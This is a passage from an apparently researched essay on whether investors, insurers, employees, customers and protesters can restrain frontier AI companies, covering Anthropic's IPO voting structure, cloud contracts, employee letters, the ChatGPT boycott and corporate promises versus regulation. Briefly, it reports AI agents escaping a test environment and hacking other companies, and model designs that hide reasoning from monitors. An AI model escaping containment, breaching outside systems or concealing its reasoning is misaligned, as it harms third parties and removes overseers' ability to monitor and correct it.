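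The stock market affected the price more than the letters did. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The final price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

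Politics may have contributed to the fall, as voters in many states had backed limits on new data centres in elections two days earlier. Reuters reported in *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (The Business Times) that the results had "crystallised political opposition" to the industry. Becht and colleagues would expect investors to react this way to signs of coming laws. But investors were also worried about valuations and the cost of data centres, so it is hard to say how much the votes mattered.

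The underwriters had little reason to help SOC. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each earned more than $110 million from the offering, and 22 banks took part, so another bank could easily have replaced one that withdrew. Citigroup had faced years of protests and boycott calls before it gave in, while SOC sent its letters four weeks before the sale. Anthropic could also dictate terms. It asked some senior bankers to promise that core members of their team would not work with its rivals for six months, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026).

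Press accounts of the listing mention no concession to Levine or SOC. At the Nasdaq, Amodei promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". Investors may not get another chance like this to press Anthropic, because it now has about $230 billion in cash and expects this to be its last share sale for the foreseeable future. It also expects to borrow more easily as a public company. If it does, lenders may become better targets for campaigners than shareholders, as they were with coal.

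### One share with 50.1 percent of the votes

The Anthropic shares sold to the public give investors little power to change the company. Its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, sets out several classes of shares with different voting rights. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10 percent of the company. Their control comes from a separate company, Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. That share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including shareholder proposals. The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

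Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, so any four of the seven can decide the result. The founders can also vote their ordinary shares. If those made up a tenth of the Class A votes, the founders would have about 55 percent of all votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, can elect and remove a majority of the directors because it holds a different special share. The trust is designed to have five independent trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to know about fields such as AI safety and national security. They can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they could replace directors until the board was willing to do so.

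| | ExxonMobil in 2021 | Anthropic after its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects most directors | All the shareholders | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who decides the other seats | All the shareholders | The founders, with 50.1% of the votes |
| What a campaign by outside shareholders could win | Three of 12 seats | None, unless the founders agree |

Engine No. 1 succeeded at Exxon because it persuaded the big index fund managers. At Anthropic, a board candidate backed by every public shareholder would still lose by 50.1 percent to 49.9 percent. Campaigners would do better to persuade the trustees, who would lose no money by siding with them.

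Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors because the trust controls the board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, shareholders will elect only about a third of the board each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A rival group would then need at least two annual elections to win a majority.

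Anthropic argues that this structure lets it put its mission ahead of profit. It warns investors that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for the public benefit. This argument has some merit, because many activist shareholders want companies to adopt AI faster. Dixon, Ryan and colleagues describe three campaigns from early 2026 in *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*. The hedge fund Starboard told TripAdvisor to move faster on AI, and Elliott pressed the London Stock Exchange Group to explain its AI plans better. Irenic told Snap that AI "can and should replace many existing roles", and a month later Snap announced that it would lay off 16 percent of its full-time staff.

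Those companies use AI but do not build frontier models. Similar investors could still one day press an AI developer to cut its safety tests. Founders who control the votes could refuse, but they could also refuse investors who want more safety, so under this structure the company's caution depends on its founders and trustees.

### Pension funds that buy automatically

Levine's letter was also weak because his funds expected to buy the shares anyway. An index fund has to buy shares in companies that join its index and sell those that leave, whatever its managers think of them.

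New York City's funds track the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies. A spokesperson for Levine said the funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined an index, according to Daily Sabah. Anthropic therefore had no reason to fear losing the city as a buyer, because the funds would buy its shares later whatever it did. If $100 billion of the city's money followed the index and Anthropic made up half a percent of it, the funds would buy $500 million of Anthropic's shares, about 70 times what they held when Levine wrote his letter.

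In May 2026, ten state attorneys general made a similar complaint about OpenAI's planned offering, saying that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of its shares (Bloomberg Government, *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*, 2026). In June, officials from Oregon, Illinois and Maryland asked Nasdaq to justify a new "fast-entry" rule for its indexes (Mason, *Oregon treasurer raises concerns over risks to pensions in SpaceX IPO*, 2026). The S&P 500, by contrast, admits companies only after 12 months of trading, so under that rule Anthropic can't join before November 2027.

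Pension boards are not strictly forced to own AI companies, since they can choose another index or have a manager leave a company out, as many have done with oil. But avoiding AI would cost them more than avoiding Anthropic. The 25 largest American public pension funds held between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies in June 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*, which defines the category broadly enough to include Apple and Tesla. New York City's share was $42.5 billion, nearly 15 percent of its pension assets, so a campaign that cut those share prices by a tenth would cost its pensioners about $4 billion.

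### Resolutions at the cloud companies

Large companies that were already public, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also build or finance AI, and their shareholders can put resolutions to a vote. The results are easy to misread when a founder has extra votes. If the founders all vote against a resolution, its support among the other shareholders is:

support among other shareholders = total support ÷ (1 − founders' share of the votes)

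Suppose a resolution on AI safety wins 20 percent of the total vote at each company. The table uses rough figures for how many votes the founders control.

| Company | Founders' share of the votes | Support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Close to none | 20% |
| Amazon | About 9% | 22% |
| Alphabet | About 51% | 41% |
| Meta | About 61% | 51% |

The same percentage of the total vote would be a clear defeat at Microsoft but a narrow majority of the outside shareholders at Meta. Meta could still ignore that majority because Mark Zuckerberg can outvote everyone else. No founder has that control at Amazon or Microsoft, but campaigners still have to persuade the big fund managers. The resolution on Microsoft's sales to oil companies won only 8.8 percent of the vote.

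Shareholder votes that fail can still warn a company of trouble. Activist shareholders raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, but Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The agreement makes the activists' warnings look better founded.

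For 2027, SOC has filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It asks each company to disclose how much revenue its AI products bring in and how much they would need to bring in to justify the spending on data centres. These are financial questions, like those Engine No. 1 asked at Exxon, and investors who don't care about AI safety might support them. If the figures are bad, the companies may build fewer data centres, which would slow AI development, but good figures would help them raise money for more. If the SEC abolishes its shareholder proposal rule, the companies may be able to keep such proposals off the ballot.

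### What a cloud partner would lose

Cloud partners have more direct power over an AI developer than its shareholders do, because they supply its computers. Amazon and Google, already among Anthropic's largest owners, bought more shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the IPO. Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom also bought shares in that sale. Anthropic has a separate class of shares for such partners without general voting rights, so their influence comes mainly from what they supply.

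Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That averages about $11 billion a year. It also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are available.

If Amazon refused to serve Anthropic, it would lose at least the $11 billion a year and part of the value of its nearly 15 percent stake, which was worth roughly $190 billion at the first day's closing price. If the refusal cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose another $19 billion, and it might also owe damages for breaking the contract. When Google gave up building custom AI tools for oil producers, it risked only part of a $65 million business. By Baron and Diermeier's reasoning, campaigners would have to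 threaten Amazon with losses several hundred times as large.

Amazon, Google and SpaceX have one reason to want Anthropic to do badly, since all three sell rival models. David Linthicum, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expects Amazon to "view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". But a partner that dropped Anthropic would use the computers for its own models or rent them to another developer. Anthropic would suffer, while AI development would continue at much the same speed. That might satisfy campaigners who object to Anthropic in particular, but it would do little for those who fear the AI race as a whole.

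Cloud companies may find it easier to stop a single use of their services. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft opened a review and in September cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, saying it did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

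Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, so it gave up little revenue. According to The Guardian, the unit moved the recordings within days of the first report and planned to store them with Amazon. If it did, the surveillance continued with a different supplier, a clear case of leakage. A customer that needs only storage can move in days, but a frontier developer would have much more trouble replacing a supplier of hundreds of thousands of scarce chips. A refusal would therefore hurt the developer more, at least until it found other capacity.

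The Microsoft case also shows why cloud companies are easier to press over what their customers do than over how powerful their customers' models are. Microsoft already had a rule against mass surveillance, and reporters found evidence that a customer had broken it. Campaigners who want a cloud company to refuse to let a customer train a dangerous model would first need a rule on which models are too dangerous, and a way to check what the customer was training.

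### When insurers stay away

Insurers have begun to avoid AI without much pressure from campaigners. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in 49 American states. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover businesses when someone sues them over an injury or damage. An insurer can file an exclusion without putting it in every policy, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers have so far made limited use of them.

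Insurers stopped covering coal partly because campaigners embarrassed them, although they knew how to price a coal mine. They are withdrawing from AI because they don't know what to charge, as there are few past losses to learn from and the technology changes quickly. They may therefore return without pressure from campaigners. Insurance against cyberattacks developed this way, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers first excluded the risk from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for it.

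Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may be unable to insure some AI risks on reasonable terms, and that after a catastrophe even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to pay. A mine with the same problem might never open because banks would refuse to lend to it, but Anthropic raised $81 billion despite disclosing the problem.

Anthropic's money came from shareholders, who hope to multiply it and accept that they may lose it. AI companies can also pay for losses themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, but it had raised roughly $60 billion from investors and was considering setting some of that aside for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. That settlement is less than 1 percent of the cash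 Anthropic has now.

Data centres are more like mines. They are expensive, they can burn or flood, and their owners often borrow to build them, so a lender may insist on insurance. But an insurer can price the risk of fire in a data centre much as it does in a warehouse, so it has no reason of its own to refuse cover. Campaigners would have to persuade insurers one by one, as they did with the Adani mine.

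Insurers could also affect AI companies through their customers. A cyber policy usually excludes bodily injury, and a general liability policy may now exclude AI, so a factory whose AI-controlled robot injured a visitor might have no cover from either. Some firms would then use less AI or demand safer models. Specialists who spoke to CNBC think insurers may set their own standards for using AI before governments do, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian report. Such standards would mainly affect how businesses use AI, so a developer could still train a more dangerous model.

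For the worst risks, insurance can restrain AI companies only if the law requires them to buy it. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The average cost to the world is $100 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own average loss is only $13 billion. An insurer covering all the damage would charge at least $100 billion a year, and no company would buy that policy by choice. If a government made the policy compulsory and no insurer could offer it, the company would have to stop.

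## Can employees and customers restrain AI companies?

Founders who hold most of the votes can ignore other shareholders, but they still need researchers to build their models and customers to pay for them. Google's staff used this leverage in 2018 to oppose Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to leave the programme, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

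The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Its staff were in a weaker position by then. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel.

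### The Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The employees who signed the letter wanted their companies to refuse the same uses, and wrote that officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in".

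They had noticed that if one of the five developers refuses a contract alone, it only passes the contract to a rival. Employees at competing companies can't sign a binding agreement for their employers, but they can show each other's managers that a company that refused would not be alone.

The managers did not stay united. On 27 February the government moved to shut Anthropic out of military supply chains, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Three days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed and said it would add wording to the contract to stop intentional surveillance of Americans. Staff, customers and journalists were all complaining by then, so it is hard to say whose complaints led to the change. It was probably a small concession, because OpenAI had maintained from the start that the contract did not allow such surveillance.

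Military work led to a union drive at Google DeepMind. By April 2025, after Google dropped its promise on weapons, around 300 of DeepMind's London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union. The drive reached a vote in 2026. A union gives protesters some protection and a permanent organisation. But when a British union wins recognition through the legal procedure, the employer has to bargain only about pay, hours and holidays. Google could therefore refuse to discuss a Pentagon contract even if every researcher joined. Staff might do better to demand a right to turn down military projects, since that concerns their own duties.

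### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

OpenAI's employees had more success with a political donation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It backs candidates for Congress who favour the AI industry. It said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. (Brockman's $25 million for the fund supporting Trump, which Rutger Bregman cited in his case for the ChatGPT boycott, was a separate gift.)

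Some of OpenAI's staff saw the donation as an attempt by their bosses to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May 2026 they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links with the fund, according to an employee cited in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. On 1 June the company said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group represented its views and that it had never given money to a super PAC. About ten days later Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to donate more, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

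Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff, and Brockman's explanation supports that. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC for which OpenAI employees said in July they would pool more than $200,000, also credits pressure from inside and outside the company, though it has an interest in that account. But the super PAC Brockman backed had expected his second payment by the end of March, before the meeting with Lehane, so he may already have been having doubts.

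The result was also smaller than it looked. Leading the Future had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it could manage without Brockman. OpenAI's distance from the fund is disputed. Lehane had advised on setting it up, and the director of an affiliated group told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his funders. Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that the company gave any money.

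### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. Since no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

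The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, several founders of Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI employee who signed, guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all staff at the frontier companies, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Her guess implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The share is large for a public statement, but most signatories took little risk because their own bosses had signed or approved.

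OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The statement was therefore partly a joint effort by companies and staff to lobby the government. As the example of the five developers suggests, companies that believe the danger is real have a reason to lobby this way.

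The signatories asked for less than many headlines suggested. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post that endorses the statement, explains that it called for preparing ways to slow down, not for slowing down now. Someone who thought a slowdown premature could still sign, which helps explain how many people did. A company could also support the statement without changing its plans.

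In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings on the Hugging Face attack. The findings alarmed Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, who resigned days later and warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. Within days Amodei and Altman had both backed pacing, and Altman promised outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. Altman had already talked in July about slowing down, so Coxon can't have persuaded him, but Coxon did get the attention of lawmakers and the public.

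On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to making them safer, and more than 100 others were doing the same. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will make up some of the delay. Amodei attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards, not to any incident. His staff may have influenced the decision, but he had also signed the July statement himself.

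### OpenAI and the state bills

OpenAI used to resist many proposals to regulate AI. On 9 September 2026 it endorsed four California bills, some of which it had earlier declined to support, and called for mandatory national safety rules. The company attributed the change to a recent jump in what its models could do (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped bring about the change. A source close to the Trump administration agreed, complaining that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best scientists.

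Other sources said that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to scrutiny of the safety incidents. Companies that expect some regulation anyway have a reason to help write it. The four bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, so its support could only sway the governor. Staff pressure, the Hugging Face attack and public opinion all pushed in the same direction that summer, and OpenAI could not be compared with a similar company that lacked outspoken researchers, because there was none.

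### Three dismissals

At the start of October it became public that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Their main concern was that people might lose the ability to monitor AI. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to see what a model is planning. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on the subject. In August Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. He says that, with OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal, he sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit.

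On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to look for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their messages on Signal, an encrypted app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

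OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, says he was told it was about how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and had asked the company to remove that access. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

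OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell why it fired the three researchers. The company had tolerated a lot of public criticism, and it did not fire the other employees who signed the July statement. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. But the three were central to the company's most sensitive safety disputes, and OpenAI has been vague about what they did wrong. Whatever the reason, Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

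### Scarce and less scarce staff

Researchers have this much influence because few people can do their work. According to Curi, some of the best have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so replacing one could cost a company more than Brockman's second donation. Companies also let researchers criticise strategy in public, which few other employers would accept.

Most people who work for AI companies don't have this protection. A company can replace a recruiter, a salesperson or a contractor who rates chatbot answers much more easily, as Google's staff found in 2024. Even a scarce researcher mainly influences decisions that require little sacrifice from the company, such as dropping a donation or endorsing a bill. But giving up a design that makes a model more powerful could put the company behind its competitors. Safety researchers may also be less secure than the people who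 make models more capable, because losing them does not delay the next product.

AI that does research could reduce the leverage that even the most sought-after scientists have over their employers. This is an inference from what makes protest work, and no study has tested it. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers quit. If people do all the work, the company loses 10 percent of its research. If AI agents do four-fifths of the work, it may lose only 2 percent. Lehane writes that OpenAI's agents can already do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

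Automation could also increase some employees' influence for a while. If AI agents do the routine work but every project still needs a few people to choose the experiments and check the results, those people become harder to replace. Their influence would last only until agents could do those tasks too, so employees who want a binding limit on automated research have a reason to press for it soon.

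### The ChatGPT boycott

Bregman had counted over 700,000 people in the boycott of ChatGPT in February 2026. After OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement, the organisers' count passed 1.5 million. That figure included people who had only signed up on the website or shared a message on social media. Nobody independent has checked it.

Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, provided better evidence. It estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295 percent more often on 28 February than the day before, or about four times as often. An increase that large can still involve few people. If 50,000 people delete the app on a normal day, about 200,000 did so that Saturday. The extra 150,000 would be one in 6,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users worldwide. Some people who deleted the app may also have kept their accounts or come back.

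OpenAI announced the change to its Pentagon contract two days after deletions jumped. This is the best evidence that the boycott had an effect, although staff had also objected. The organisers wanted much more, including an end to the company's political ties to Trump.

There is little sign of lasting financial damage. OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly users at the end of March, about the same as a month earlier. Several million people could have left without changing the rounded figure, but a mass departure would have shown. OpenAI's revenue was then about $2 billion a month. Even if all 1.5 million boycotters had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the company would have lost only 1.5 percent of that.

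Bregman's argument depended on the cancellations scaring investors. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment on 27 February, the day before deletions jumped, and the total had grown to $122 billion by the end of March. The investors did not leave, but this is a weak test because most of the money had been promised before the boycott peaked.

Many people who left ChatGPT went to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. This was a good result for people who objected to the Pentagon contract, because the new customers made up for some of the business Anthropic had lost by refusing the military's terms. If companies expect customers to reward refusals, they will have less financial reason to accept such terms.

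Anthropic's gain in subscribers did not help slow AI development, because Anthropic spends its revenue on the same things as OpenAI, mainly researchers and computing power, and competes to build the most capable model. If new subscribers help Anthropic catch up, OpenAI has more reason to hurry. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that it matters to some extent which company is ahead, but its rivals were free to keep training during those weeks.

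To slow the whole industry, customers would have to stop paying for frontier models altogether, which many would find much harder than switching apps. Businesses would also have to join, since they spend far more than the price of a $20 subscription.

### Protests at company offices

Some campaigners have protested outside the companies' offices. In June 2025 about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind in London over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That August British politicians wrote about the promise the company had broken with that model. In September two activists went on hunger strike, one outside DeepMind and the other outside Anthropic in San Francisco. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind in London. In March about 200 people marched between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in San Francisco. In November Zvi's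 *AI #195* advertised a protest at Anthropic on the day its shares began trading.

The San Francisco marchers asked each chief executive to promise publicly to pause if the other companies did too. A company that made this promise wouldn't have to change anything while the others kept going. But once the others had stopped, each company would gain by secretly continuing, so inspectors would have to check that every company had paused.

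Protests of this size can't disrupt a company's work, and few customers will have noticed them. Their most likely audience is the staff who walk past. Four months after the San Francisco march, more than a thousand AI employees signed a statement based on the same point, that nobody wants to slow down alone. Many more of them probably signed because of the Hugging Face attack than because of the march.

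## Do company promises replace law or prepare the way for it?

The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to act, and several of their employers backed them. Other companies have made promises in order to avoid regulation. Winning a promise may set campaigners back if it weakens demand for the law they wanted. But a promise can also make a law more likely, by showing that the change is affordable and giving the company a reason to want its competitors held to the same rule.

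Campaigns have ended both with and without laws. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) describes how Greenpeace in 1995 occupied Brent Spar, an oil storage platform that Shell planned to sink at sea. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 percent, and Shell gave in after two months. Shell had complained that many politicians were openly hostile, so governments were part of the pressure. Nestlé held out for years against boycotts over its marketing of infant formula, and governments stepped in instead. India effectively banned the promotions in 2003. San Francisco officials acted without waiting for a campaign, voting in 2010 to stop McDonald's giving away toys with unhealthy children's meals. The company began charging 10 cents for the toy.

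### A company, a regulator and a boycott

Egorov and Harstad's model has a company, a regulator and an activist group. In a hypothetical example with only the company and the regulator, the company is polluting a river. Stopping would cost it $10 million a year voluntarily and $15 million under a government rule, because of inspections and paperwork. The regulator values the clean-up at $20 million a year, but running the rule would cost her $4 million, so a rule is worth $16 million to her. Both sides prefer a voluntary clean-up to a rule, but the company would most like to do nothing.

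If the company had no way to make a believable promise, the regulator would impose the rule at once. If it can promise, she has a reason to wait, because a voluntary clean-up would save her $4 million a year. But if the company knew she would always wait, it would never clean up. So neither side can behave predictably. In the model, each acts at a rate that leaves the other just willing to wait:

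company's yearly rate of cleaning up = *r* × (*s* − *q*) ÷ *q*

regulator's yearly rate of imposing a rule = *r* × *c* ÷ *k*

Here *r* is the yearly rate at which both sides discount the future, *s* is the value of the clean-up to the regulator, and *q* is the cost of running the rule. The company pays *c* for a voluntary clean-up and an extra *k* under a rule. If *r* is 5 percent, the company cleans up at a rate of 20 percent a year and the regulator acts at a rate of 10 percent. Waiting is then worth as much to the regulator as acting, since 20 × 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 16.

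Together the two rates come to 30 percent a year, so the river stays dirty for about three years and four months on average. If the company could not have made a promise, the river would have been clean from the start. The company cleans up voluntarily in two cases out of three. If the rule cost $8 million a year to run, the regulator would be more willing to wait, the company could take advantage of that, and the average delay would rise to 5.7 years.

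Activists can boycott a company but can't impose a rule on it. If there is no regulator, each side loses money during the boycott and hopes the other will give up first. The company can end the boycott by cleaning up, so its ability to make a promise helps the activists.

If the regulator is ready to act, the company cleans up at the same 20 percent rate with or without a boycott, because that is the rate that keeps the regulator waiting. The boycott instead makes a rule more likely. If it costs the activists a tenth of what the clean-up is worth to them, the rate at which the regulator makes a rule rises from 10 to 13.5 percent a year while the boycott lasts. The reason is rather artificial, since the regulator doesn't care about the boycott. The rate rises because the activists would not keep up a boycott that didn't make a rule more likely.

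The model therefore suggests that a company's ability to make promises helps activists when no government is likely to act, and harms them when a government is. Egorov and Harstad (2017) write that this fits the pattern of more activism in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. It also fits the climate movement's turn to companies after the Senate gave up on cap-and-trade.

In the model, companies' promises are permanent, but Ford, Google and most of the soy traders broke or withdrew theirs. A regulator who expected that would have less reason to wait. The basic model also has only one company. Egorov and Harstad cite work by Lyon and Salant on industries with several companies, in which one that activists have forced to cut its emissions comes to support a law requiring its competitors to do the same.

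### Promises shown to voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on whether voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to limit the harm they do, weaken demand for government regulation. The participants were voters, government officials and activists, and the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules.

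The effect on activists is the most troubling for campaigners, because activists are the most likely to demand a law. Malhotra (Stanford GSB, 2019) argues that companies may go beyond what the law requires to persuade citizens and politicians that stricter rules are unnecessary.

Promises were most likely to persuade people that no law was needed when every company in the industry had joined. This is difficult for campaigners, because wide participation also helps a promise work, as it did with the soy moratorium, which nearly all the traders joined. A promise from one or two companies leaves a visible problem for lawmakers to solve.

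These experiments measured opinion, so they can't show how often a promise has stopped a law. A voter may find a law less urgent after hearing about a voluntary programme and still vote for a candidate who supports the law. Companies also make promises while they lobby, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in real cases.

### From forest pledges to a forest law

Companies made many promises on deforestation, and a law followed anyway. The European Union's deforestation regulation entered into force on 29 June 2023, according to CEPS's *Forests foreign policy and trade* (2023). That was 17 years after the soy moratorium began. The regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood. Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that businesses must show that these goods are deforestation-free and were produced legally. An importer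 must file a statement before the goods go on sale and give customs the statement's reference number.

The law has a looser cut-off date than the soy moratorium. It bars goods from land cleared after 2020, while the moratorium's final cut-off was July 2008. A Brazilian farmer who legally cleared forest in 2015 can sell soy from that land in Europe, although the moratorium's members would have refused it. But the law covers every company that sells these goods in the EU, including those that never made a promise.

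Evidensia's *Facing up to supply chain divergence* describes a progression in which voluntary checks on suppliers became compulsory. *Hardening corporate accountability in commodity supply chains* (Berning and Sotirov, 2023) instead emphasises the change in who is in charge. It finds that the regulation, which was meant to close regulatory gaps, relies mostly on the state and reduces the role of private rules and market incentives. So voluntary schemes developed some of the methods, and their shortcomings gave the EU a reason to legislate.

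In 2025, some large food companies that had already paid to trace their suppliers, including Nestlé and Ferrero, opposed a further delay to the EU's deforestation law, as the middle view predicts. The EU delayed it anyway, for the second time. The law was originally supposed to apply from December 2024, and each delay added a year. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) describes "several setbacks" to the law, which is now due to apply on 30 December 2026, or in June 2027 for small firms.

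The EU has also changed what the law covers. Miljö & Utveckling's *EU ändrar i EUDR* (2026), a Swedish report, describes the September 2026 revision, which removed leather, soybeans for sowing and several rubber products. The revision added coffee extracts and more palm oil products, but only from December 2027. The European Commission said companies would struggle to trace leather, but accepted that exempting it could leave gaps and move the risk of deforestation further along the supply chain. The Commission will look at leather again in 2030.

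There is little sign that voluntary promises caused these delays. Exporting countries and many businesses objected to the cost and paperwork, and in 2025 the Commission blamed its own computer system. It is harder to say whether the EU would have passed the law sooner if no trader had made a promise, because there is no similar industry without promises for comparison.

### An American climate law that lasted three years

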